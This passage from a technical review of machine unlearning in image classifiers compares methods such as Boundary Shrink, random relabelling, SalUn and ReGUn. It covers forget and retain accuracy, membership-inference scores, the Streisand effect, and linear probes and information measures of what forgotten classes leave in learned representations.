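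Boundary Expanding is faster than retraining largely because it processes fewer images. Ten epochs on the 5,000 forgotten images take 50,000 image passes, while retraining for 30 epochs on the other 45,000 takes 1.35 million. That is 27 times as many, close to the measured speed-up of 29.7. The speed-up would be larger if retraining took more epochs or the forget set were smaller. In *MUBox*, a benchmark of 23 unlearning methods, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) found that both boundary methods took about 0.002 of the retraining time, a speed-up of roughly 500, when the forget set was 1,000 images. Fan and colleagues measured speed-ups between these two for forgetting a tenth of CIFAR-10 scattered across classes.

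### A later experiment with the opposite ranking

In 2026, Yong and colleagues found that random-label unlearning performed much better than Boundary Shrink, assuming that the method they call "Amnesiac" is relabelling. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, starting from weights pretrained on CIFAR-100, and used each of seven methods to unlearn all 5,000 airplane images. For comparison, they trained ten reference networks without airplanes, and an eleventh that they held out. The held-out network had a forget accuracy of 0% and a retain accuracy of 98.74%. They then repeated the accuracy test on harder datasets and other networks. Each cell below gives forget accuracy, then retain accuracy.

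| Dataset and network | Original | Boundary Shrink | "Amnesiac" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 98.65% / 98.35% | 13.55% / 84.27% | 0.00% / 97.87% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 99.41% / 96.87% | 1.41% / 49.77% | 0.00% / 91.18% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 96.79% / 91.99% | 0.22% / 44.55% | 0.00% / 90.85% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 92.22% / 74.63% | 10.04% / 58.23% | 1.00% / 76.48% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny (a small vision transformer) | 99.80% / 99.95% | 9.81% / 87.44% | 0.00% / 84.15% |

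Graves and colleagues introduced two methods that later authors call "Amnesiac", relabelling and subtracting stored updates, and Yong and colleagues don't specify which one they ran. Their settings (the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.001 and mostly five epochs) are consistent with relabelling, which trains the network, but subtracting stored updates can also end with some training to repair the network.

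The CIFAR-100 result is stronger evidence for relabelling. The original ResNet-18 trained for up to 200 epochs in batches of 128, and about 72% of those batches contain at least one image of a given class. Subtracting the updates from those batches would have undone most of the training, and five epochs of repair could hardly have brought retain accuracy back to 91.18%. When Li and colleagues used subtraction to remove a CIFAR-10 class, retain accuracy fell to 65.09%, and the stored updates took up 428 GB.

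If "Amnesiac" is relabelling, the two experiments trained the random-label method on different data. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on the relabelled forget set alone, and *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) describes its random-label baseline the same way. The relabelling method that Graves and colleagues designed also trains on the retain set, as does the version that Habbati and colleagues use. Correctly labelled images can repair damage as it happens, so the engineer can take larger steps and reduce forget accuracy to zero. This would explain why random labels left forget accuracy at 10.40% in the 2023 experiment and 0% in the 2026 one.

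It doesn't explain the reversal on the remaining data. Retain accuracy with random labels was about the same in both experiments, at 98.49% and 97.87%, but with Boundary Shrink it fell from 99.24% to 84.27%. Yet Boundary Shrink's published recipe uses no retained images, and both teams fine-tuned for ten epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$.

The architecture is one possible cause. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using running averages from the training images. If only airplanes pass through during unlearning, those averages drift towards airplanes, however low the learning rate is. *Supplementary Materials for CLUE* suggests that a similar drift may occur in another unlearning method. The transformer result fits this explanation, since vision transformers normally don't use batch normalisation. On CIFAR-100, Boundary Shrink lowered retain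 accuracy by 12.5 points for ViT-Tiny and 47.1 points for ResNet-18, even though ViT-Tiny's learning rate was ten times higher.

But ResNet-18 can also stay accurate on the remaining data after Boundary Shrink. In MUBox, its retain accuracy was 98.20% after it forgot a CIFAR-10 class. Programmers can freeze the running averages during fine-tuning, so a difference in the code could explain both results, though neither team tested this.

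Using the retain set does not always preserve the network's accuracy. ViT-Tiny lost almost 16 points of accuracy under "Amnesiac", more than under Boundary Shrink. Yong and colleagues trained it at a learning rate of at most 0.0003 but unlearned at 0.001, which may have been too high.

### Comparisons with equal access to data

The CLUE appendix has the most useful comparison of the three methods, because all of them had only the forget set. The CLUE team also tuned on one class and reused the settings on others, which is closer to real use, where an engineer can't know in advance which class someone will want removed. Each row of the table averages two forgotten classes and again gives forget accuracy, then retain accuracy on training images.

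| Dataset and network | Random labels | Boundary Shrink | Boundary Expanding | Retrained reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Base | 22.5% / 83.8% | 37.1% / 95.7% | 36.4% / 95.1% | 0% / 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Base | 0% / 63.2% | 0% / 77.4% | 0% / 66.0% | 0% / 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 14.3% / 82.2% | 19.9% / 88.6% | 10.6% / 86.3% | 0% / 99.7% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 7.5% / 53.5% | 1.7% / 63.8% | 1.9% / 61.3% | 0% / 87.6% |

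Boundary Shrink kept more retain accuracy than random labels in all eight combinations of class, dataset and network, by an average of 10.7 points. Some of that lead comes from weaker forgetting, especially on CIFAR-10, since a method that changes the network less will usually damage it less. But on CIFAR-100 with ViT-Base, every method drove forget accuracy to zero, and Boundary Shrink still kept 14 points more retain accuracy than random labels. So with equal data, the two methods again rank largely as they did in 2023.

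The ranking of the two boundary methods is less stable. With ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, Boundary Expanding had a retain accuracy of 78.3% and Boundary Shrink 68.7% when the network forgot class 0. When it forgot class 12, Boundary Expanding had 53.8% and Boundary Shrink 86.2%. On Caltech256, which has more classes and larger photographs, all three methods made the network forget a class almost completely, and their retain accuracies were within about three points of one another.

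All three methods did far more damage in CLUE than in the 2023 experiment. On CIFAR-100 with ViT-Base, even Boundary Shrink was 22 points below the retrained reference. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) treats this as a general weakness of methods that use only the forget set, which save time and reduce the privacy risk but often lose accuracy on the retained classes.

SalUn trains a masked part of the network on random labels, and its results with and without retained images give a rough idea of how much those images help. In CLUE's tests, SalUn without retained images had a forget accuracy of 18.33% and a retain accuracy of 95.51% with ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. In MUBox, the ordinary version, which trains on retained images, had a forget accuracy of 3.48% and a retain accuracy of 100% with ResNet-18. The networks differ, so only part of the improvement may come from the retained images.

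Foster and colleagues gave their random-label method, "Amnesiac", access to the retain set, but gave Boundary Shrink only the forget set. Amnesiac randomly relabels the forget set and then fine-tunes on the retained data. In separate experiments, they removed the rocket class from CIFAR-100 and one person from a collection of 105 celebrities. They measured retain accuracy on test images.

| Task and network | Original | Random labels, then retain set | Boundary Shrink |
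|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket, ViT | 94.7% / 88.9% | 0% / 87.9% | 0% / 87.6% |
| Rocket, VGG11 | 77.0% / 66.3% | 0% / 64.3% | 13.0% / 66.2% |
| One face, VGG11 | 93.9% / 94.0% | 0% / 99.7% | 79.4% / 93.6% |

Random labelling with the retain set removed the class completely every time. Boundary Shrink did little harm to the other classes but hardly forgot the face. Chen and colleagues intended it for face recognition but had tested it on the faces of only ten people. Foster and colleagues chose their settings using a single class, so better tuning for faces might have lowered the 79.4% accuracy on the forgotten face.

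MUBox compares the two boundary methods using the settings from the original paper. After class forgetting on CIFAR-10, their forget accuracies were almost equal, at 21.76% for Boundary Shrink and 23.68% for Boundary Expanding. Boundary Shrink's test accuracy was 83.05%, against 84.15% for the retrained reference, and Li and colleagues consider the networks' test accuracy well preserved. However, their test set includes the forgotten class. If Boundary Shrink recognised about 22% of that class's test images, as it did with the training images, they contributed about 2.2 points to its overall test accuracy. Its accuracy on the nine retained classes would then be about 90%, against 93.5% for the reference.

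### Forgetting part of a class, or scattered images

Chen and colleagues designed their methods for whole classes. Li and colleagues also tried them on forget sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, which were drawn from one class, drawn at random from all classes, or chosen because the original network's loss on them was low or because it was high. The table includes SalUn, whose retain accuracy was 100% throughout. For the other two methods, each cell gives forget accuracy, then retain accuracy.

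| Forget set | Reference's forget accuracy | Boundary Shrink | Boundary Expanding | SalUn's forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 airplanes | 0% | 21.76% / 98.20% | 23.68% / 98.40% | 3.48% |
| 1,000 airplanes | 93.40% | 22.50% / 91.53% | 22.60% / 91.49% | 100% |
| 1,000 from all classes | 90.10% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 98.60% |
| 1,000 with the lowest loss | 93.10% | 84.50% / 94.34% | 85.30% / 94.39% | 100% |
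| 1,000 with the highest loss | 67.30% | 98.10% / 100% | 98.30% / 100% | 75.90% |

Both boundary methods, when used to forget 1,000 airplane images, lowered accuracy on those images by about 71 points too much. Most of the accuracy lost on the remaining data was probably on the 4,000 airplane images that the network was supposed to keep. If the network misclassified those as often as the forgotten ones, they would account for 6.3 of the 8.5 points that Boundary Shrink lost on the remaining data.

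When the 1,000 images came from all ten classes, neither method visibly affected them, probably because the false labels work against one another. Airplanes labelled as ships push the boundary between the two classes one way, and ships labelled as airplanes push it back, whereas in a forget set made up only of airplanes, every false label lowers the airplane logit. The low-loss images may have had more effect than a random selection because they came mostly from a few easily recognised classes, although Li and colleagues don't give the class breakdown.

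Two tests with poisoned data fit this explanation. In one, Li and colleagues swapped the labels of 5,000 training images between pairs of classes, and the boundary methods left nearly all the wrong labels in place. In the other, they added a small patch to 5,000 images and labelled them all as class 0 so the patch would trigger that answer. The images in this forget set shared one label and one visual feature, and both boundary methods removed the effect of the patch while keeping accuracy high.

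SalUn failed in the opposite direction on the 1,000 airplanes. It still recognised all of them, while the retrained reference missed 6.6%. The 4,000 correctly labelled airplanes in the retain set probably outweighed the relabelled ones.

Plain random labels can still cause wrong answers on a small, scattered forget set. Foster and colleagues removed 100 random CIFAR-10 images from a VGG11 network. Random labels followed by training on the retain set reduced accuracy on those images to 51.3%, compared with 91.0% for the retrained reference. Boundary Shrink left accuracy at 92.2%, which is closer to the reference, but the original network scored 92.0%, so Boundary Shrink may have done almost nothing.

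### The size of the forget set

Li and colleagues varied the forget set from 100 to 1,000 images of one class. The boundary methods had little effect on the smallest sets, but accuracy on the forgotten images fell rapidly as the sets grew. Small sets also provide very little training when the number of epochs is fixed. In batches of 64, as in the 2023 experiment, 100 images give two weight updates per epoch and 1,000 give sixteen.

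Beyond that point, more images of the class made little difference. Boundary Shrink left a forget accuracy of 22.50% with 1,000 airplane images and 21.76% with all 5,000. This suggests that Boundary Shrink can remove most of a class using only some of its images, which helps an organisation that has lost part of the data. But if someone wants only their own photographs removed, the network may also stop recognising other people's photographs of the same thing.

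Removing several classes one after another also lowers accuracy on the retained classes. When the CLUE team used Boundary Shrink to remove two CIFAR-10 classes in turn from ViT-Base, forget accuracy fell to 3.42%, but test accuracy on the retained classes was 84.23%, nearly 13 points below the reference.

Huang, Foo and Liu (2024), in *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning*, test random-label unlearning with the full retain set on forget sets of 10% and 50% of the training data, scattered over all classes. Their CIFAR-10 results for the 10% set match those of Fan and colleagues to the second decimal, so the two papers probably report the same experiment. Forget accuracy ended slightly below the reference's with the 10% set (slight over-forgetting), but reached 95.20% with the 50% set, above the reference's 92.09% (under-forgetting). The network may under-forget the larger set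 because it needs much longer to learn 25,000 arbitrary labels than 5,000. Retain accuracy stayed above 99.5% in both cases.

The results were much worse for a vision transformer on TinyImageNet. Random labels lowered retain accuracy to 42.73% when forgetting a tenth of the data and to 32.18% when forgetting half, while the retrained reference models stayed above 99%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone lowered it only to 87.97% and 86.20%, respectively. The random labels therefore seem to have caused most of the loss, even though the network had every retained image available to recover from it.

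## Whether the outputs match a model that never saw the data

Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability. If one ten-class network gives a photograph 0.95 for ship, and another gives it 0.20 for ship and about 0.09 for every other class, both predict "ship". A membership attack can use the difference in probabilities, so an unlearned network may match the retrained reference on accuracy and still reveal which images its owner removed.

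### Why the target is not zero

An attack that looks for confident predictions will pick out some images that the network was not trained on, because almost any network classifies them confidently.

Cadet and colleagues retrained ten ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 from different starting weights, leaving out the same tenth of the training images (the forget set) each time. They then ran an attack meant to distinguish forget-set images from test images. The attack classified 10% of the forget set correctly for all ten networks, whereas random guessing would do that for about 0.1%. Since none of the networks had trained on the forget set, the most likely explanation is that some images have a similar loss in every network.

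An unlearning method could push an attack's success to zero only by making the forget set look less familiar than ordinary unseen images. The literature calls this the Streisand effect, after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made it famous. An attacker can exploit it by looking for images on which the network is unusually uncertain. Suppose ordinary images nearly always have a top probability above 0.3, while the forgotten ones sit near 0.11. An attacker who picks out images below 0.2 will find almost every forgotten image, and learn both that it was in the training data and that someone wanted it removed.

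Papers report membership scores on two scales. The first is the share of forget-set images that the attack classifies as training data, and the reference model can have any score on it. The second measures how well the attack distinguishes forget-set images from unseen ones, and the reference model should score near 50%, the same as guessing. On this second scale, 30% is as revealing as 70%, because the attacker can swap the two answers.

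### The 2023 attack and its two explanations

Chen and colleagues scored each method by the attack's success on the forgotten class, with the retrained network's score as the target. Both boundary methods came close to the target on CIFAR-10 and on faces, and Boundary Shrink came closer than Boundary Expanding. The random-label method scored below the target on CIFAR-10 and above it on faces. Chen and colleagues attribute the high score to facial patterns being harder to erase. They published these results as a chart with few numbers in the text, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

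They then looked at the entropy of the outputs,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k ,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and $\ln 10$, about 2.30, when ten classes share it equally. The original network had low entropy on all its training images, including the forget set, and higher entropy on test images. Retraining without the forget set raised the entropy there. The boundary methods produced a similar distribution, but random labels raised the entropy much further.

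Chen and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the random-label result. They cite "excessive uncertainty" when they introduce Boundary Shrink, but when discussing the entropy results they say that the network predicts all the forgotten images as one specific class.

Excessive uncertainty is a much more likely explanation. When the random labels are redrawn, the optimal prediction gives each wrong class a probability of one ninth. Its entropy is $\ln 9$, or 2.20, which is close to the maximum. Confidently assigning every image to one class would give an entropy near zero, the opposite of what they measured. Random labels that stay fixed would eventually produce confident predictions, but these would be spread over nine classes. Their accuracy results also rule out a single class for all the images, since the model still assigned 10.40% of the forgotten training images, or 520 of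 5,000, to their original class.

A weaker version of the second explanation could still hold. If the network gave nearly every forgotten image 0.12 for frog and 0.11 for each of the other eight wrong classes, it would label nearly all of them "frog" with an entropy of 2.20. The shared label would give an attacker another clue, but it wouldn't explain the high entropy.

Chen and colleagues also drew attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. On forgotten faces, the retrained network no longer focused on the face. After Boundary Shrink the network focused only on the background, and after Boundary Expanding mostly on areas outside the face. Chen and colleagues conclude that the outputs contain hardly any information about the forgotten data. A few pictures are weak evidence for this, particularly as a network can focus on the background and still be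 conspicuously uncertain.

### When a lower score is worse

The networks' membership scores can be compared directly in the airplane-forgetting experiment by Yong and colleagues. Of the seven methods they tested, "Amnesiac" is probably relabelling with the retain set, and UNSIR damages the network with artificial noise images and then repairs it.

| Network | Membership score | Difference from the reference | Retain accuracy |
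|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.1% | +54.8 | 98.35% |
| Retrained reference | 26.3% | 0 | 98.74% |
| Boundary Shrink | 22.1% | −4.2 | 84.27% |
| UNSIR | 20.1% | −6.2 | 27.55% |
| "Amnesiac" | 4.2% | −22.1 | 97.87% |

Yong and colleagues mark lower scores as better, which puts "Amnesiac" first among the seven methods and Boundary Shrink sixth. Ranking by closeness to the reference puts Boundary Shrink first and "Amnesiac" last. The second ranking fits their own definition of output forgetting, which requires the unlearned network's outputs to match a retrained network's, but they describe the "Amnesiac" result as strong output forgetting.

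If the score is the share of forgotten airplane images that the attack classified as training data, the attack flagged about one in four for a network trained without airplanes and only one in 24 after "Amnesiac". That is too much forgetting, and random labels could well cause it by spreading the predicted probability too evenly across classes.

Boundary Shrink matched the reference closely but lowered retain accuracy by about 14 points. The match may also come from two errors that partly cancel. The network still labelled 13.55% of the forgotten airplanes as airplanes. If the attack classified all of those as training data, it classified only about 10% of the other forgotten airplanes that way, well below the reference's 26.3%. A close score means little by itself, since UNSIR came within about six points of the reference even though it wrecked the network.

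### A larger benchmark

Deep Unlearn, the 2024 benchmark by Cadet and colleagues, tested sample forgetting on a much larger scale. It compared 18 methods on nine combinations of five image datasets and two architectures, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. Each forget set was a random tenth of the training data. Each method got three tuning searches of 100 trials, then final runs from ten initialisations. The study involved more than 100,000 models.

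The main attack trains a simple classifier to separate forget-set images from unseen ones by their loss. If its accuracy is $a$, the benchmark scores a method's "indiscernibility" as

$$1 - |2a - 1| ,$$

which is 1 when the attack does no better than guessing. Because the classifier learns which group has the higher loss, it can detect too much forgetting as well as too little.

Successive random labels, which in this benchmark also train on the retain set, did well on this test. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the attack's accuracy was 73% on the original network and 49% both after random labels and after retraining. Forget accuracy was 55% in both cases, and test accuracy was 52% after random labels and 55% after retraining. So random labels don't always make the forget set conspicuous. But the tuning favored settings that matched a retrained network's accuracy and defeated the attack, and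 an engineer who is unlearning to avoid retraining has no such network to tune against.

Cadet and colleagues ranked the methods by how often each one fell into the best-performing group across the nine combinations. Random labels ranked fifth for matching the reference's accuracy and fourth for indiscernibility. Because of ties, eight methods were ahead of them on each measure. Their accuracy rank was seventh for ResNet-18 but second for the transformer. They fell into the worst group for indiscernibility once, but this means little because it evidently happened on handwritten digits, where they scored 0.98 and every other usable method scored 0.99 or 1.00.

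A weakness of the main attack is that it applies the same rule to every image. Suppose networks that never saw a particular cat photograph usually give "cat" a probability of about 0.9, and a network that has unlearned it gives 0.6. A value of 0.6 is unremarkable among images in general but unusual for this one. The benchmark's second test, a likelihood-ratio attack called U-LiRA, can catch this by computing for each image

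$$\frac{\Pr[\text{output} \mid \text{trained on the image, then unlearned it}]}{\Pr[\text{output} \mid \text{never saw the image}]} .$$

A ratio far above 1 suggests that the network once trained on the image. Estimating the two probabilities takes many models with different forget sets, and Cadet and colleagues generated 640 models on CIFAR-10. They ran this attack only on their best-performing methods and discuss no result for random labels, so the good membership scores for random labels rest on the weaker attack. Two methods, Masked Small Gradients and Convolution Transpose, resisted both attacks. The first resets selected weights, the second flips the weight grids inside the network's filters, and both then train on the retain set.

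Cadet and colleagues argue that comparing a new method only with gradient ascent or successive random labels is inadequate. They write that most new papers test against a few old baselines and leave out recent competitors, and that random labels don't consistently beat other methods across datasets. They recommend NegGrad+ as a baseline, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They have a good case for including stronger competitors, but their rankings don't support replacing random labels with NegGrad+. The two tied on accuracy, and random labels ranked one place higher on indiscernibility. The case for dropping plain gradient ascent is much clearer, since it ranked eleventh on accuracy and tenth on indiscernibility.

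### Copying the network's behaviour on unseen images

If the goal is to make forgotten images look unseen, a natural approach is to train towards the network's behaviour on images that really are unseen. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, do this with a method called ReGUn. It needs a held-out set of labelled images that the network never trained on, and each step works as follows:

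1. Take a batch of forget-set images and count how many belong to each class.
2. Draw a held-out batch $B_h$ with the same number of images from each class.
3. Run the original network on these held-out images and average its probabilities into one target,

$$q = \frac{1}{|B_h|}\sum_{x\in B_h} p^{\text{orig}}(x) .$$

4. Train the network towards $q$ on every image in the forget batch, and towards the true labels on a batch from the retain set.

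Averaging makes the target much less specific than the idea suggests. Suppose the forget batch contains two trucks, a ship and a cat, and the original network gives each held-out image 0.9 for its own class. The target is then roughly 0.45 for truck and 0.23 each for ship and cat, and the network trains towards this target on all four images. In a random batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, each class makes up about a tenth, so the target is close to 0.1 for every class. That is also the optimum for random labels drawn from all ten classes.

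Mirlach and colleagues contrast ReGUn's target with uniform and random ones. For scattered forget sets, though, the target's main difference from random labels may be that it is smooth and makes training less noisy. Training on the retain set must be what keeps most of the forgotten images correctly classified.

Their own ablations support this. When they made the model forget a tenth of TinyImageNet, the average gap to the reference was 3.00 with held-out images matched by class and 3.06 with held-out images drawn regardless of class. Computing the target with a retrained network instead of the original also gave 3.00. Performance was already fairly stable with 1% of the held-out set, or about 90 images, which is too few to cover all 200 classes.

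The method still did well in their comparisons. The table gives results for Swin-T, a vision transformer, after forgetting that tenth of TinyImageNet. The simpler attack uses only the loss. The stronger one compares the network's probability for the true class with the average from four networks that never saw the forget set. Both should score about 50%. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised network on the forget set.

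| Network | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Stronger attack | Simpler attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.98% | 61.03% | 86.40% | 94.70% |
| Retrained reference | 59.54% | 59.27% | 50.30% | 50.35% |
| ReGUn | 63.30% | 52.72% | 49.86% | 45.54% |
| SalUn | 64.36% | 49.88% | 55.77% | 52.21% |
| AMUN | 53.01% | 51.06% | 55.35% | 51.92% |
| Bad Teacher | 61.06% | 55.71% | 28.24% | 31.62% |

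Bad Teacher is a clear case of the Streisand effect. Its forget accuracy is within two points of the reference's, so an accuracy check would reveal almost nothing wrong. But its attack score of 28.24% means that the forgotten images look much less like training data than unseen images do, and an attacker who reverses the attack's predictions scores 71.76%.

ReGUn has the best score against the stronger attack, but SalUn and AMUN are closer to the reference against the simpler one. ReGUn's test accuracy is also 6.5 points below the reference's. Its average gap from the reference across retain, forget and test accuracy and the stronger attack is 3.05, compared with 5.93 for AMUN and 7.03 for SalUn.

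The ranking changes in other settings. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 to forget, AMUN's gap was 1.46 and ReGUn's was 2.00. With 1% of TinyImageNet to forget, SalUn's gap was 3.73 and ReGUn's was 5.82, partly because ReGUn lowered forget accuracy to 52.89%, below the reference model's 61.48%. Mirlach and colleagues did not test plain random labels or the boundary methods. SalUn is the nearest substitute, but it also freezes half the weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing random targets.

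ReGUn is poorly suited to forgetting a whole class. If every image in the forget batch is a truck, the held-out images are trucks too, and the original network classifies them as trucks. The target is then mostly "truck", so training towards it reinforces the label the network should forget. Mirlach and colleagues found that a retrained network provides a better target in this case, but unlearning is unnecessary if a retrained network is already available.

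## What stays in the learned representation

Accuracy checks and output-based membership attacks cover only part of what a network computes. ResNet-18 turns each image into a representation of 512 numbers. A head for ten classes has ten rows of weights, so at least 502 independent directions in that representation have no effect on any logit. Yong and colleagues base a short proof on this. Take a retrained network and add a fixed vector $u$, with $Wu = 0$, to the representation of every forgotten image. Then

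$$W(\phi(x)+u)+b = W\phi(x)+b .$$

The altered network and the retrained one give identical outputs, so no test of the outputs can distinguish them. But if $u$ is long enough, a linear probe can pick out every forgotten image. The proof shows only that such a hidden difference is possible. Four research groups have looked for one in networks that unlearned whole classes.

### Probing for a forgotten class

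Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the larger ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet. They removed either one class or a group of classes, repeated each experiment with five to ten choices of what to remove, and measured all results on test images.

Besides a linear probe, they used the nearest-class-centre test, which averages the representations of each class into a centre $\mu_k$ and assigns each image to the closest centre:

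$$\hat y(x) = \arg\min_k \|\phi(x) - \mu_k\| .$$

A class does well on the centre test only if its images lie closer to their own centre than to any other, which favours compact clusters. A probe can also use a direction in which the class differs slightly but consistently from the rest.

After random-label unlearning, output forget accuracy was below 1% in all six settings. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten classes under the two tests.

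| Classes removed | Original, probe | Retrained, probe | Random labels, probe | Retrained, centre | Random labels, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one | 94.02% | 77.35% | 92.49% | 47.06% | 80.25% |
| CIFAR-10, three | 94.00% | 67.33% | 90.25% | 37.07% | 73.22% |
| CIFAR-100, one | 75.00% | 85.20% | 79.00% | 70.40% | 87.20% |
| CIFAR-100, ten | 75.90% | 60.94% | 72.08% | 43.18% | 62.22% |
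| TinyImageNet, one | 60.80% | 46.40% | 58.00% | 71.20% | 69.20% |
| TinyImageNet, twenty | 66.08% | 30.36% | 57.82% | 44.30% | 42.72% |

After one CIFAR-10 class was removed, the network never predicted that class, but a new linear classifier trained on its features could identify the class almost as well as one trained on the original network's features. SalUn, which freezes half the weights, scored 92.57% under the same probe, so the freezing made no difference here.

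Gao and colleagues also tracked one run as it unlearned the airplane class. Output forget accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while results on both tests hardly changed for the rest of training. This fits the random-label loss, whose gradient to the feature extractor shrinks once the head has lowered the true class's probability.

### Why a retrained network can separate a class it never saw

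The retrained network scored 77.35% because many features it had learned from the other nine classes also describe the missing one. A network learns about wings and sky from birds and about metal surfaces from trucks, so an airplane produces an unusual combination of familiar features. The probe learns to recognize that combination by training on thousands of labelled airplanes. Much of the knowledge a probe measures therefore comes from the probe's own training.

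For this reason, only the excess over the retrained reference counts as a trace of the forgotten data. For one CIFAR-10 class, the excess is 15 points, so the trace is much smaller than it appears from the 92.49% alone.

The gap between the random-label network's probe accuracy and the retrained network's lower accuracy grows when more classes are removed. Gao and colleagues removed ten CIFAR-100 classes that formed two complete groups of related classes, such as large carnivores, so few similar classes remained to supply the missing features. The retrained network's probe accuracy was 24 points lower than with one class removed, but the random-label network's was only 7 points lower. Removing a single class is therefore a weak test, because the retrained network can learn so many of that class's features from similar classes.

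With a single CIFAR-100 class, the order reverses, and the retrained network scores 85.20% while the random-label network scores 79.00%. The retrained network also scores higher than the original network, which trained on the class. Part of this may be chance, since results varied widely between the five classes tested, with standard deviations of 5.9 points for retraining and 11.6 for random labels.

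Another likely cause is that probe accuracy on one class does not count images from other classes wrongly assigned to it. On the retained classes, the retrained network's own head scored 76.01% and the probe 74.09%, a loss of about 190 of the 9,900 test images. If the probe moved most of these to the added class, it gave that label to far more images than the 100 that belong there. The random-label network lost no retained accuracy under the probe. In the centre test, random labels are again ahead, by 17 points, so the reversal is poor evidence that they erased the class more thoroughly than retraining would.

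Pretraining can hide a trace almost completely. Gao and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The probe scored 97.71% on the "retrained" network and 98.64% after random-label unlearning. ImageNet contains airliners, trucks and many breeds of dog, so pretraining had already exposed the reference network to most of the classes it was supposed to lack. The one-point difference is therefore weak evidence of how much the unlearned network forgot.

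Gao and colleagues want the network to keep less information about the class than a retrained network would have. They propose a head whose rows are the class centres, rebuilt every epoch while only the feature extractor trains. They write that their variants consistently score below the reference under a probe. With one class removed, the random-label variant did so on CIFAR-100, at 59.20%, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 85.71%, above the reference, and its output forget accuracy there was still 80.70%. Scoring below the reference may also have a drawback, because it means losing features that the network would have learned from the retained classes anyway.

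### Old knowledge or a new mark?

A high probe score after random-label training may come from the training itself rather than from old knowledge. Random labels teach the network to give every forgotten image roughly equal logits on the remaining classes, and a linear probe can detect that pattern.

Suppose there are three retained classes, an image from one of them has logits 8, 0 and 0, and a forgotten image has logits 2, 2 and 2. A linear probe could keep the old weight rows for the retained classes and score the forgotten class as the average of the three logits plus 3. The retained image's score for the forgotten class is then 5.67, which is below 8, and the forgotten image's is 5, which is above 2, so the probe classifies both correctly. A linear probe can learn this rule exactly because the average of the logits is a linear function of the representation.

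The network must still distinguish trucks from other classes to produce flat outputs only for trucks. Random-label training with a retain set therefore favors keeping trucks separable. Retraining without trucks does not, so the retrained network can treat most trucks as automobiles.

A measure of mutual information supports this explanation. Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, ask how much a layer's features $Z_\ell$ reveal about a yes-or-no variable $Y$: whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. If one image in ten does, the answer is at most 0.47 bits. They estimate the information by training another network to work out $Y$ from the features, then combine the later layers into an index,

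$$\frac{\sum_\ell \big[I(Z_\ell^{\text{unlearned}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}};Y)\big]}{\sum_\ell \big[I(Z_\ell^{\text{original}};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{\text{retrained}};Y)\big]} .$$

The index counts only the information that a network's features reveal beyond what the retrained network's features reveal, so the retrained network scores 0. The original scores 1. If the sums were 0.90 bits for the original, 0.70 for the retrained network and 0.86 for the unlearned one, the index would be 0.16 divided by 0.20, or 0.8. A negative index means that the unlearned network's features reveal less than the retrained network's.

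Jeon and colleagues removed one class from CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, and five classes from ImageNet with ResNet-50.

| Method | CIFAR-10: forget accuracy | CIFAR-10: index | ImageNet: forget accuracy | ImageNet: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.07% | 0.830 | 0.04% | 1.002 |
| SalUn | 0.01% | 0.936 | 10.33% | 0.343 |
| Bad Teacher | 0.10% | 1.014 | 1.99% | 1.152 |

By this measure, random labels removed about a sixth of the excess information in the features on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. Yet the outputs of the same CIFAR-10 network showed more forgetting than those of the retrained network. A membership attack classified none of the forgotten images as training data after random labels, compared with 10.64% for the retrained network.

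Bad Teacher's index of 1.152 is the clearest sign that unlearning added a new trace to the representation. Leftover knowledge could keep the index near 1 but could hardly push it well above 1. Imitating an untrained network on the forget set seems to have made the forgotten classes easier to single out than they were before unlearning.

SalUn's ImageNet result shows that unlearning can also remove more from the features than from the outputs. The SalUn network still classified about a tenth of the forgotten images correctly, while the random-label network classified almost none correctly. Even so, the SalUn network's features revealed much less about the forgotten classes.

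The index relies on a lower-bound estimate, so a poorly trained estimating network makes the features look less informative than they are. Its denominator is also small when the original and retrained networks are similar, which magnifies small errors. Jeon and colleagues left out the early layers because the two networks hardly differ there. The index was nevertheless stable across their five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.01 for all three methods.

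### A class can be rearranged and still stand apart

Yong and colleagues used a probe and CKA on networks that had unlearned the airplanes in CIFAR-10. "Amnesiac" here is probably relabelling again. The CKA columns show how similar each network is to the group of ten retrained networks.

| Network | Probe, airplanes | Probe, other classes | CKA, airplanes | CKA, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
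| Original | 98.20% | 98.11% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Retrained | 45.14% | 98.26% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| "Amnesiac" | 74.68% | 97.45% | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| Boundary Shrink | 49.38% | 85.19% | 0.443 | 0.750 |

The CKA of 0.087 can be compatible with the results of Gao and colleagues, who found the forgotten class almost as separable as before. In the "Amnesiac" network, airplanes remained far more separable than in the retrained network, even though their arrangement was almost unrelated to the retrained network's.

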